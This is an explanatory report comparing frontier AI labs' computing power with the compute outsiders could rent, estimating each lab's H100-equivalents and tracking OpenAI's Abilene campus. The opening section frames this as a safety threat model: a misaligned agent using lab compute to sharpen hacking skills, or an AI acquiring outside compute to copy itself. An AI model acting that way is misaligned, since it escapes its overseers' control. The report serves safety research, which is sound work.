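# Frontier AI labs' computing clusters and the market for rented compute: growth to 2030

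## What is being compared, and how it is measured

Frontier AI labs are the companies that develop the most capable AI models, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. They train and run their models in data centers full of AI chips, the largest of which draw around a gigawatt of electricity, about the output of a nuclear reactor. Cloud companies rent out the same kinds of chips, by the hour or under long contracts, to anyone who can pay. The labs' computing power and the rental supply are both growing fast, but it is hard to say whether any one lab's computing power is growing faster than the supply an outsider could rent, or how large the gap may be by 2030. Companies seldom publish the numbers, and the choice of definition can change the answer by a large multiple.

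The ratio of lab compute to rentable compute matters to AI safety researchers because the larger it is, the more an AI gains from being inside a lab. Labs now use AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, for their own research, and these agents run experiments on the lab's chips. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the company's research organization was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labor. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organization Apollo Research, identifies the compute that agents can allocate at their own discretion as especially important to track, since an agent with goals its makers did not intend could use it to improve its own hacking skills, for example. An AI acting outside a lab would have to obtain its own compute.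 The UK's AI Security Institute already tests for this ability, which its *Frontier AI Trends Report* lists among those a model would need to copy itself across the internet.

### Chips and the H100-equivalent

An AI chip is a processor that does huge numbers of simple multiplications and additions in parallel, which is most of what a neural network requires. Nvidia's are called GPUs (graphics processing units), Google designs its own TPUs, and Amazon has a line called Trainium. A cluster is a large group of these chips connected by a fast network so that they can work on one job together.

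A new chip may do several times the work of an old one, so chip counts alone are a poor way to compare fleets. Epoch AI (2026), a research group that estimates how much AI hardware exists and who has it, therefore converts every fleet into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match its peak speed. It divides each chip's peak speed in 8-bit operations per second by the H100's 1,979 trillion, then multiplies by the number of chips. Numbers stored in 8 bits are coarse but precise enough for most AI work. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so one million TPUv7s equal about 2.3 million H100e. Amazon's Trainium2 performs 1,299 trillion operations per second, so one million of them equal about 660,000 H100e.

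Nvidia normally quotes chip speeds "with sparsity", a shortcut that doubles the figure but that most uses cannot exploit, so Epoch AI halves the quoted speed when it estimates a data center's computing power. It counts 8-bit operations because, to its knowledge, most frontier training runs use them, though a lab serving a finished model to customers may well use even lower precision. The unit measures theoretical peak speed, so it does not account for how quickly a chip can fetch data from memory or how much of the day it sits idle. Some of these distortions cancel out when labs and outsiders are compared as a ratio in the same unit, but only to the extent that they have similar chips, and outsiders may well end up with older ones.

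### Power

Companies disclose power figures more readily than chip figures, so many estimates of computing power start from gigawatts. These gigawatt figures can refer to different quantities. IT power is the peak draw of the computing equipment alone, while total capacity also covers the rest of the site's needs, mainly cooling. Epoch AI assumes that total capacity is 1.2 times IT power at sites belonging to the biggest technology companies and 1.4 times elsewhere, unless it has better evidence about a particular site. On these assumptions, a site with a total capacity of one gigawatt has between about 710 and 830 megawatts for computing. Some tallies count only the rated power of the chips themselves, which is roughly half of what the site draws.

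Companies do not always make clear whether their capacity figures refer to IT power or whole-site power. OpenAI has published its total capacity in gigawatts, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives a 90% probability that the company meant IT power. If it meant whole-site power, its computing capacity is lower by a factor of between 1.1 and 1.7.

The same documentation gives the figures needed to calculate how much computing power a gigawatt of IT power can support. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server, networking and other equipment, so a gigawatt runs about 690,000 of them, or 690,000 H100e. A chip from Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, needs about 2,090 watts in the common GB200 server but does the work of 2.53 H100s. A gigawatt runs about 480,000 of these chips, equivalent to 1.2 million H100e, which is about three quarters more computing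 power than it supports with H100s.

Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that the energy efficiency of AI hardware as a whole improves by roughly 40% a year, so growth in power understates growth in compute. OpenAI's power capacity tripled in 2024 and again in 2025, while Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that its computing power grew about fourfold each year.

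### Owners, renters and users

Most of the world's AI chips belong to the hyperscalers, the handful of companies with the largest data centers. Epoch AI (2026) lists them as Microsoft, Alphabet (usually called "Google" in these counts), Amazon, Meta and Oracle. Neoclouds are smaller, newer companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. The largest, CoreWeave, had 850 megawatts of active capacity in early 2026, according to Epoch AI. There are dozens of others, including Nebius, Nscale and Lambda.

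The owner of a chip is often not its user. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, so a table of owners lists their chips under Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle or CoreWeave. The same table overstates the compute available to Google DeepMind. Google owns more AI compute than any other company, but it says that about half goes to its cloud business, and DeepMind shares the rest with search, advertising and other internal uses. Until recently, SpaceX used its chips for its own models. It now rents part of its capacity to other companies, including Anthropic and Google, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* notes. Renting can also lead to double counting. Microsoft rents chips from neoclouds and rents them on to its own customers, so adding up what each cloud company offers counts those chips twice.

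Lab compute means all the compute a lab uses, whoever owns it. Microsoft, Amazon and Google run the labs' models on their own platforms for their own customers, and it is debatable whether that compute counts as the labs'. Epoch AI counts it if the lab pays for the chips. It therefore includes the chips that run Anthropic's models this way, because Anthropic pays for them, but excludes those Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models, because OpenAI did not. This choice changes the estimates by perhaps 10% to 25%. For the safety question, control of the chips matters more than who pays for them. A lab may be unable to switch a partner's chips to research, so much of this compute arguably belongs outside the total.

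Only part of a lab's compute goes to research, and the rest serves customers. Research compute covers far more than the final training run that produces a named model. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* also lists experiments at various scales, synthetic data and models that the company never releases. Research compute is closer to what an AI agent inside a lab might get to use, but outsiders can estimate total compute much better, and a lab can move chips between uses. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models to more secure environments. Within a week the number of chips assigned to one kind of training on those models had fallen by 59.2%, and other models had taken up about 85% of the difference. Those chips moved between research projects, not between research and serving customers, but the shift suggests that a lab can reassign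 chips easily. Total lab compute is therefore best treated as an upper limit on what AI agents inside the lab could use.

### Announced, contracted and operational capacity

Much of the confusion about AI data centers comes from mixing up announced, contracted and operational capacity. Announced capacity is a stated plan. Contracted capacity is covered by a signed agreement but may take years to arrive. For example, Anthropic's multi-gigawatt deals with Amazon and Google, signed in April 2026, deliver capacity in steps over several years. Operational capacity is running now. Plans can be delayed, and a site can stall even after construction begins, as the second phase of Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin did in January 2025. Epoch AI adds planned sites to its database only once construction has started and completion looks likely.

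The number of chips sold also differs from the number running, because installation takes time. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of those were running if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two. A lab with 2 million H100e would have 10% of the chips sold, but 17% of the chips running if installation takes two quarters.

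The evidence is incomplete even for sites that are clearly operating. Epoch AI's database, built from satellite images, permits and company statements, covered an estimated 46% of the world's operational AI compute in early December 2026, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%. Analysts can estimate a building's power from the rooftop cooling equipment visible in satellite images, but they cannot tell from those images who is renting the chips.

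### Three senses of purchasable compute

Purchasable compute is the AI computing power that a buyer outside the frontier labs could obtain for money at a given date. That sounds precise and isn't, because "could obtain" depends on how long the buyer can wait and whom the buyer can outbid. Three readings are useful, each contained in the one before:

- *Total cloud capacity* is everything that cloud companies rent out, including what the frontier labs rent.
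- *Non-lab cloud capacity* leaves out the labs' share. It is what all other customers rent, plus whatever stands vacant.
- *Open capacity* is what a new customer could actually get within weeks.

A lab's relative size depends heavily on which part of the cloud market it is compared with. Suppose cloud companies have 100 units of compute to rent out. Frontier labs rent 60, including 20 rented by one lab. Other customers have 38 under contract, and 2 are free. That lab's compute can then be correctly described as a fifth of total cloud capacity, half of the capacity not rented by frontier labs, or ten times the free capacity.

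Total cloud capacity is the easiest of these to estimate but the least informative about how much compute an outsider can rent. When SpaceX agreed in 2026 to rent its entire Colossus 1 data center, about 300,000 H100e, to Anthropic, total cloud capacity rose by that amount, but outsiders could rent no more than before. The compute a lab rents is also counted in this denominator, so the ratio for a lab that rents all its compute can never exceed one, however dominant the lab becomes.

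Non-lab cloud capacity better reflects what the rest of the world has secured, and what a patient, well-funded buyer might obtain as contracts expire. It still somewhat overstates the capacity that outsiders can rent. Google's cloud business, for instance, includes the chips that run its Gemini models for companies. Those customers buy the model's output and cannot load a different model onto the chips.

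Open capacity best fits the situation of an AI with some money and little time. It is also the hardest to measure, because it depends on the price the buyer will accept and can disappear whenever one large customer signs a contract. All three describe a whole market, and any single buyer would normally get a small part of it.

### The ratio and how it changes

With the terms settled, the comparison is a simple fraction:

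ratio = lab compute ÷ purchasable compute

If a lab's compute grows by some factor over a year, and purchasable compute by another, then

next year's ratio = this year's ratio × (lab's growth factor ÷ market's growth factor)

The ratio of a lab's compute to the compute available to rent rises whenever the lab's compute grows faster, whatever the starting point. It can rise even while the amount outsiders can rent is growing. Suppose a lab has 10 units and the market offers 20, a ratio of 0.5. If the lab quadruples to 40 over a year and the market doubles to 40, the ratio doubles to 1, although twice as much compute is available to rent.

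Epoch AI has an illustration of this kind with more realistic growth rates. Two leading labs start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple it every year, while the world total triples. Setting the world total at 100 and carrying the arithmetic forward gives the following:

| Year | World | Two labs | Everyone else | Labs ÷ everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 80 | 0.25 |
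| 1 | 300 | 80 | 220 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 900 | 320 | 580 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 2,700 | 1,280 | 1,420 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 8,100 | 5,120 | 2,980 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 24,300 | 20,480 | 3,820 | 5.4 |

Everyone else's compute includes chips that are never rented out, such as those Meta uses to choose advertisements, so it is not the same as purchasable compute, but the same pattern applies to both. Everyone else's compute grows every year, 48-fold in all, yet the labs' compute still goes from a quarter of that amount to more than five times as much. Most of this shift comes late, when the labs' growth starts to cut into what is left for everyone else. The calculation stops working in the sixth year, because the labs would need more chips than exist. Before then, either the labs' growth has to slow or the world has to build chips faster.

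The stock of AI chips in place can grow at a different rate from sales of new chips for a while. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. The stock roughly tripled in 2025, but its growth rate will eventually approach that of sales. For example, a stock that goes from 1 to 3 in one year has gained 2. If sales grow 2.5 times a year, the stock gains 5 the next year and reaches 8, which is growth of 2.7 times, and the year after that it grows less than 2.6 times. If the market grew 2.5 times a year, a lab that kept quadrupling its computing power annually would increase the ratio by 60% a year, compared with a third under the table's growth rates.

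Both factors also have to be in the same unit. Labs tend to report gigawatts, while market analysts measure the rental business, which they call GPU-as-a-service, in dollars. Neither grows at the same rate as H100e. Epoch AI estimates that 70% annual growth in spending on AI hardware buys roughly two to three times the computing capacity, because chips keep getting cheaper for the work they do. Comparing a lab's fourfold growth in compute with a market's 70% growth in dollars therefore makes the gap seem to widen much faster than it does. Rental revenue can also overstate growth in capacity, because higher prices increase the market's size in dollars without adding chips. The price of an hour on a GPU rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026.

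## How much compute the labs had at the end of 2025

The five frontier labs with the most compute had about 6 million H100e between them at the end of 2025, out of roughly 16 million running worldwide. Epoch AI published figures for each lab in September 2026. The table gives the median estimates in millions of H100e, with growth rates and world shares calculated from them.

| Lab | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90% range, 2025 | Growth in 2025 | Share of 16 million |
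|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.39 | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 4.5× | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 0.42 | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 3.8× | 10% |
| Anthropic | 0.21 | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 5.7× | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 4.0× | 6% |
| xAI | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 3.0× | 4% |
| All five | 1.47 | 6.13 | | 4.2× | 38% |

Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains that the ranges come from Monte Carlo models. Each model draws a random value for each uncertain input, calculates the lab's compute, and repeats this many times. The median is the middle result, and the 90% range leaves out the lowest and highest 5%. Some inputs are guesses, so the ranges are partly guesses too. OpenAI's narrow lead over DeepMind could easily be an error.

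The evidence is much better for some labs than for others. OpenAI has published its power capacity, and xAI's parent company has published details of its data centers. The Anthropic figure starts from a competitor's estimate. The figures for DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs depend on guesses about how their parent companies divide up their chips.

### From OpenAI's gigawatts to H100e

OpenAI put its capacity at 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI first adjusts these figures for possible errors. OpenAI apparently rounded them to the nearest 0.1 gigawatts, so each could be off by 50 megawatts, which is a quarter of the 2023 figure but less than 3% of the 2025 figure. Epoch AI also allows for mistakes in OpenAI's count and for the small chance that the company meant whole-site power rather than IT power. The adjusted figure for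 the end of 2025 is 1,950 megawatts of IT power, with a 90% range of 1,441 to 2,291.

The next step is to estimate which chips used that power. OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on multi-year contracts, so chips it began using in 2023 were probably still in its fleet in 2025. Epoch AI assumes that the capacity OpenAI added each year had the same mix of chips as Nvidia's sales, after a delay of half a quarter to two quarters for installation. If Nvidia sold equal numbers of a 1,500-watt chip and a 1,000-watt chip in a year when OpenAI added 100 megawatts, Epoch would attribute 60 megawatts to the first chip and 40 to the second.

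By the end of 2025, this method gives about three Hopper chips (the generation that includes the H100) for every two of the newer Blackwells. At the wattages given earlier, a group of three Hoppers and two Blackwells draws about 8.5 kilowatts and does the work of about 8.1 H100s. OpenAI's 1,950 megawatts could run about 228,000 such groups, or 1.84 million H100e. The full model's median is lower, at 1.74 million, probably because OpenAI still had some A100s, an older chip that does less work per watt.

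As its mix of chips changed, OpenAI's fleet rose from about 520 H100e per megawatt at the end of 2023 to 640 a year later and 920 at the end of 2025. The capacity it added in 2025 provided more than 1,000 H100e per megawatt.

Epoch AI checked the result against OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing, which was $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Spending was rising quickly, so the annual rate at the end of 2025 was higher than the total for the year. If spending grew smoothly, it reached about $24 billion a year by December. Renting one H100e at $1.70 an hour costs about $14,900 a year, so $24 billion would rent roughly 1.6 million. Epoch AI's own version of this calculation, which uses a range of growth patterns and prices, has a median of 1.64 million and a 90% range of 1.14 to 2.41 million.

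The agreement is reassuring, but the two methods are not fully independent. Epoch AI takes OpenAI's gigawatts to mean IT power partly because that reading fits the spending data better. If they referred to whole sites, OpenAI's compute would have been only just over 1 million H100e. Nvidia also wrote in its annual report that one "AI research and deployment company", a phrase OpenAI uses to describe itself, had contributed a meaningful amount of its revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. Nvidia did not give the amount, but 1.74 million H100e would be about 13% of everything it had sold by the end of 2025.

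The two methods' estimates differ more for 2024. The spending method gives 506,000 H100e for the end of that year, and the power method gives 384,000. The ranges overlap, but the medians imply that OpenAI's compute grew 4.5-fold in 2025 by the power method and 3.2-fold by the spending method. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled that year, so OpenAI's grew either much faster or only slightly faster than the world's, depending on which method is right. Epoch AI trusts the power method more, because OpenAI disclosed its year-end capacity directly, whereas the spending method requires inferring a year-end rate from annual totals.

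### Anthropic and xAI

According to Quartz (2026), OpenAI told investors in an April 2026 memo that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity in 2025, compared with OpenAI's 1.9, and was short of compute. Both companies were preparing to go public, so OpenAI had an obvious reason to choose a low figure. Epoch AI still uses the estimate, but with a wide range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts.

Anthropic's chips are more varied than OpenAI's. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's Trainium2 used about half of Anthropic's power and provided around 750 H100e per megawatt, compared with about 980 for its Nvidia chips and Google TPUs. The exact split has little effect on the estimate of Anthropic's compute, which falls only from 1.3 to 1.11 million H100e when Trainium2's share of power rises from 20% to 80%.

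Independent evidence supports a total of about one million H100e for Anthropic. Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, had about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, or 470,000 H100e. A site in Mississippi that Anthropic probably also uses had about 200,000 H100e. In April 2026, Anthropic said it was using more than one million Trainium2 chips, which is at least 660,000 H100e. It also rents Nvidia chips and TPUs, which are not included in that figure.

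Anthropic's spending is harder to reconcile with the estimate of its compute. The company reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, 42% of OpenAI's total, but it had an estimated 68% as much compute as OpenAI at the end of the year. Much of Anthropic's capacity may have arrived late in 2025, and Trainium chips and TPUs are cheaper than Nvidia's chips. Accounting differences could also explain part of the gap.

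Anthropic's growth rate is less certain than it appears in the table. Epoch AI had no power figure for 2024, so it calculated that year's compute from spending. Anthropic was spending about $3.6 billion a year by December, which pays for 209,000 H100e at $1.95 per H100e-hour. The 5.7-fold growth therefore compares a figure based on spending with one based on power. If the spending method underestimates Anthropic's compute, some of that growth comes from the change in method.

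xAI is the simplest case, because its parent company owned most of its chips and has described them in securities filings. Its Colossus data centers in Memphis had at least 554,000 H100e at the end of 2025, and xAI probably rented another 30,000 to 120,000 elsewhere. Epoch AI's announcement and its methodology page give slightly different medians, 615,000 and 635,000, but the difference is too small to affect any comparison here.

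### Google as lab and landlord

Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). It supplies chips to its own lab, DeepMind, and rents them to DeepMind's competitors, including Anthropic. Its chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, said in 2025 that the company expected around half of its computing capacity to go to its cloud business that year. For 2026, Google forecast that the cloud business would get "just over half" of its machine-learning compute. It has not said clearly whether it measures this share in power, dollars or operations per second.

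To estimate DeepMind's compute, Epoch AI starts with all the compute Google owned at the end of 2025, about 5 million H100e. TPUs accounted for 3.7 million of this and Nvidia chips for most of the rest. Subtracting chips not yet installed leaves about 3.4 million H100e running, with about 1.7 million each for the cloud business and Google's internal uses.

DeepMind uses both halves, because the cloud half includes the chips that run its Gemini models for businesses. Epoch AI assigns DeepMind 35% of the cloud half, about 0.6 million H100e, and 57% of the internal half, just under 1 million, which gives the 1.58 million in the table. That leaves about 1.1 million H100e in the cloud half for outside customers and for running other companies' models. On these assumptions, Google, the world's largest owner of AI chips, was renting out less than a third of its running fleet, and part of that went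 to Anthropic.

Both percentages are largely guesswork. Epoch AI's best evidence about the internal half is an expense line, mainly for shared AI research, in the accounts of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Alphabet spent $16.8 billion on it in 2025, while OpenAI spent about $19 billion on research and development. That makes it plausible that DeepMind had around 1 million H100e for research alone, since Google's own chips cost it much less than OpenAI pays to rent Nvidia's. But nobody outside Google knows how much of the expense was for compute rather than salaries, data or legal costs.

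The research firm SemiAnalysis attributes about 40% of Google's compute to DeepMind's training, which points to a higher figure. If half of Google's compute goes to the cloud business, that leaves only 10% for search, advertising, other internal uses and running Gemini for consumers. This seems too little, so either the SemiAnalysis figure is too high or the two companies are counting differently. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind's share of Google's fleet is between about a third and two thirds.

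Meta has no comparable cloud business, but its lab shares chips with the systems that choose posts and ads for Facebook and Instagram. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100e at the end of 2025, and about 1.7 million were running. Epoch AI assigns about half of those to Meta Superintelligence Labs, plus a small amount of rented capacity.

The evidence for an even split is thin, and Epoch AI calls its choice of range, 33% to 80%, "vibe-sy". Some analysts said on a podcast in mid-2025 that 50% to 60% of Meta's chips ran recommendation systems, and SemiAnalysis attributes about half of the compute Meta added that year to the lab. Meta said early in 2025 that most of its capital spending that year would go to its core business, but that includes spending unrelated to AI, so the lab's share of AI chips could still be large. Later in the year, Meta hired aggressively for the lab and promised it "industry-leading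 levels of compute".

The estimates for 2024 are based on even less evidence. Epoch AI's range is 214,000 to 775,000 H100e for DeepMind and 124,000 to 480,000 for Meta's lab. The table's growth rates for these two labs are therefore close to meaningless.

### The world total and the installation lag

The figure of 16 million H100e assumes that chips come into use one quarter after they are sold. Because sales are growing so fast, each extra quarter of delay would remove millions from the count. Manufacturers sold about 4 million H100e in the last three months of 2025, a fifth of the cumulative total.

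There is little evidence on how long chips take to go from sale to use. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. However, chip makers may record a sale when a chip arrives at a server manufacturer, well before it reaches a data center. Delays can also be industry-wide, as in early 2025, when overheating racks held up many of Nvidia's new GB200 systems for months after delivery. A lag of one quarter is a reasonable central assumption.

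If the lag is two quarters, the world total falls to 12 million, which by itself would raise OpenAI's share from 11% to 15%. But a longer lag also means that fewer of OpenAI's chips were new Blackwells, which could lower its compute by as much as 17% for the same amount of power and bring its share down to about 12%. The shares of DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs hardly change, because a longer lag shrinks their parent companies' running fleets along with the world total. Only Anthropic's and xAI's shares rise in full proportion to the fall in the world total, because estimates of their compute depend little on the lag. With these changes, the five labs' combined share rises from 38% to about 45%, which fits Epoch AI's view that it was probably under half.

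The number of chips sold is uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives 90% ranges that mostly span a factor of two for individual chip types and quarters. The estimates are best for Nvidia, which reports its revenue in detail, and worst for Amazon's Trainium. They leave out smaller chip designers and don't subtract retired chips, though probably few chips sold since 2023 are out of use.

The five labs' combined compute grew about 4.2-fold in 2025, while the world's stock roughly tripled. If both figures are right, the labs' share rose from about 27% to 38%. The share probably did rise, since OpenAI's compute grew faster than the world's by either method, and Anthropic was catching up with OpenAI in revenue and funding. The size of the increase is much less certain, because it depends on the poor 2024 estimates for DeepMind and Meta's lab.

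### Who owns and uses the rest

The five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Their share includes most of the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic rent. The hyperscalers bought only a little more than half of Nvidia's data center products by revenue, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. Their share of all compute is higher because Google and Amazon also kept the chips they designed.

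Chinese companies owned just over 5%, less than any one of the American hyperscalers. That figure excludes smuggled chips and any capacity Chinese companies rented abroad. The remaining quarter or so belonged to xAI, neoclouds such as CoreWeave and many smaller owners, for which Epoch AI has no full breakdown.

Roughly 10 million H100e were running outside the five labs at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI, the likely users include smaller AI developers and companies running open-weight models, which anyone can download. Others run recommendation systems or work on image generation, biology and robotics.

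Much of that compute was not for rent. Going by the medians above, Google's other internal uses took about 0.7 million H100e and Meta's recommendation systems about 0.8 million. That leaves a little over 8 million H100e as the upper limit on cloud capacity for customers other than the five labs. The true figure must be lower, since Microsoft, Amazon and many other owners also keep chips for their own use. OpenAI alone therefore had at least a fifth as much compute as all those customers combined, and the five labs together had at least three quarters as much.

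### The share that goes to research

About half of OpenAI's compute went to research and development in 2025, according to Epoch AI, and the rest ran its products for around a billion users. Half of OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e is about 870,000. The split is based on reported spending of about $8 billion on research compute rather than a count of chips, so it is an average over the year and could be wrong if research used cheaper or more expensive hardware than the products did.

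Research had a larger share of OpenAI's compute in 2024 than in 2025, so its research compute grew more slowly than the total. If the share was two thirds in 2024, research compute rose 3.4-fold, from about 260,000 to 870,000 H100e, while the total rose 4.5-fold. A lab's total compute can therefore grow faster than the rest of the world's while its research compute grows only at the same rate as the rest of the world's. This matters for AI agents inside the lab, because their experiments compete with paying customers for chips.

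Epoch AI notes that Anthropic also spent most of its 2025 compute budget on research and training. Google doesn't publish this split, but if DeepMind had around 1 million H100e for research, it may have had more research compute than OpenAI even though its total compute was lower.

### What has changed in 2026

The end of 2025 is still the last date for which the labs can be compared on the same basis, because Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of its publications, includes no lab-by-lab update for 2026 as of December 3. Spending figures show that the two largest renters, OpenAI and Anthropic, have grown a great deal since then. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, more than its reported cloud bill for the whole of 2025, and puts the growth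 of OpenAI's spending at threefold a year. In testimony that Epoch AI cites, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave the company's 2026 compute budget as $50 billion, about three times the 2025 total.

The identifiable new capacity includes about 200,000 H100e added at the Indiana campus in the first half of 2026 and about 280,000 from Anthropic's lease of Colossus 1. Together, they equal about 40% of the compute Anthropic had at the end of 2025.

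The world's total compute has also kept rising, growing 2.6-fold over a year according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, Google's chip supplier, shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, more than half as much as Google's total TPU stock nine months earlier. Spending by OpenAI and Anthropic is growing faster than the world's compute, but spending is an imperfect measure of computing capacity.

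## OpenAI's Abilene campus and the other Stargate sites

The largest data center serving OpenAI is a campus of eight buildings in Abilene, Texas. It is the flagship of Stargate, a $500 billion plan for AI data centers that President Donald Trump announced in January 2025. *OpenAI Expands Stargate With Five New Data Centers Across the US* (Jackson, 2025) lists the venture's leaders as OpenAI, Oracle, the Japanese telecoms group SoftBank and the investment firm MGX. Abilene is the only Stargate site known to be running, and analysts have tracked the construction of each building, so it is a good test of how quickly announced computing capacity begins operating.

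### Who built the campus and who uses it

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, a dated log of the site, puts the first land clearing at the end of May 2024, before Stargate was named. The site already had a 200 MW substation, built in 2022, which Epoch AI considers large enough for the first two buildings. The campus now gets power from the grid, including local wind, and from its own gas turbines.

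Converge Digest's *OpenAI Infrastructure Tracker* lists six partners at Abilene. Lancium, a Texas energy company, owns the land. Crusoe, a builder of AI data centers, put up the buildings with money from the investment firms Blue Owl and Primary Digital Infrastructure. Oracle leases the buildings, owns the Nvidia chips inside them and rents the computing power to OpenAI.

Epoch AI estimates that the whole campus cost $31.2 billion. It assumes a cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, with $26 billion for servers and networking and $12 billion for buildings, land and utilities. At those proportions, Abilene's servers and networking cost about $21 billion and everything else about $10 billion. OpenAI pays for the campus over time through rent.

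Although Oracle is a cloud company, outside customers can't rent the Abilene chips, and the land next door isn't open to them either. OpenAI had planned to expand the campus to 2.1 GW but dropped the plan in early 2026. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia then gave Crusoe a $150 million deposit and helped it court Meta as a tenant, partly to keep chips from its rival AMD off the site. Microsoft, a hyperscaler, eventually took the 900 MW expansion, one of the largest blocks of capacity that a lab has given up.

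### Abilene's capacity at each date

The table follows Epoch AI's log. The whole-site figures assume 147 MW per building.

| Date | Buildings running | IT power | Whole-site power | H100e | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 26, 2025 | 1 | 103 MW | 0.15 GW | 127,000 | Crusoe announcement, satellite image |
| December 24, 2025 | 2 | 206 MW | 0.29 GW | 255,000 | State building filing, satellite image |
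| May 23, 2026 | 4 | 412 MW | 0.59 GW | 509,000 | Estimate from images and an Oracle post |
| September 10, 2026 | 6 | 618 MW | 0.88 GW | 764,000 | Oracle's earnings call |
| November 1, 2026 | 8 | 824 MW | 1.18 GW | 1,019,000 | Estimate from the pace of construction |

The planned 1.2 GW is whole-site power for all eight buildings. If the November estimate is right, the campus is complete.

In spring 2026, different versions of Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) put Abilene's whole-site capacity at 0.3 GW, counting two buildings, or 0.6 GW, counting four. Buildings 3 and 4 looked finished in a satellite image from March 24, but fewer cars were parked beside them than beside the first two, a sign that they were not yet fully running. On April 22, Oracle wrote that 200 MW was operational, which fits two buildings of 103 MW each. Epoch AI now thinks buildings 3 and 4 started in late May, so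 0.3 GW was the better figure for April.

Oracle has confirmed six buildings. Epoch AI guessed the date for the last two from their appearance. In March, Building 8 looked about as far along as Building 3 had the previous September, and Epoch AI allowed seven more months. But according to its revised log, Building 3 took eight months from that point. At the same pace, Building 8 would be ready in late November. For early December, it is safest to say that at least 618 MW of IT power is running, and probably all 824 MW.

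At full size, Abilene has 59% as much compute as OpenAI's whole fleet had at the end of 2025 (1.02 million H100e against 1.74 million). It needs only 42% as much electric power, because all its chips are Blackwells and much of the older fleet was Hoppers. The 2025 total already included the first two buildings. The other six added about 764,000 H100e in 2026, more than xAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025. They increased OpenAI's compute by only 44% from its 2025 level, whereas it had been growing about fourfold a year. Matching that rate in 2026 would have required most of the new compute to come from other sites.

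By computing power, Abilene is the second-largest AI data center that Epoch AI tracks, after xAI's Colossus 2. Its computing power is about an eighth of the 8 million H100e that was the upper limit for all cloud customers outside the five labs at the end of 2025.

### How outsiders estimate a site's power

Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so a building's cooling equipment is a good guide to its power. In satellite images of Abilene, that equipment appears as rows of rectangular units with 24 fans each, which analysts recognize as air-cooled chillers. Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, and the model predicts a unit's capacity from features such as its type, its size and its number of fans. A simple formula turns that into IT power:

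IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The formula divides by an overhead because the chillers also remove heat from lighting and power supplies. Epoch AI then applies the ratios given earlier to get whole-site power.

The model's cooling estimate closely matches the figure derived from a permit for one building at a Google data center in Omaha, Nebraska. The building has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, from which the model estimates 210.5 MW of cooling. The permit lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, or about 212 MW using standard conversions.

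Most estimates are rougher because the same chiller can run at different settings, so its true capacity could be half or twice the model's figure. Where Epoch AI had other evidence, its estimates were between 77% and 118% of the reference value, though it had partly tuned the model to those cases. Epoch AI thinks 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. The worst errors come from misidentifying equipment. Epoch AI once calculated 1.5 GW for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, an unrealistic amount for its size, because it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. The method does not work on Amazon's standard buildings, which have no visible fans.

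Permits provide some of the missing information. Backup generators and gas turbines pollute the air, so developers must tell local authorities how many they will install and how large they are. The applications often include blueprints, and building permits give expected completion dates. But the plans in permits can change, and some large sites have far less backup power than they would need to run at full load.

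A disclosed chip count is better evidence than cooling. Crusoe has said that each Abilene building holds 50,000 Blackwell chips. At 2,090 watts per chip, that comes to about 105 MW, close to the 103 MW that Crusoe reported. At 2.53 H100e per chip, the same count gives the 127,000 H100e in the first row of the table. For most sites, Epoch AI has to estimate the number of chips from the power and infer the type of chip from the owner and the opening date.

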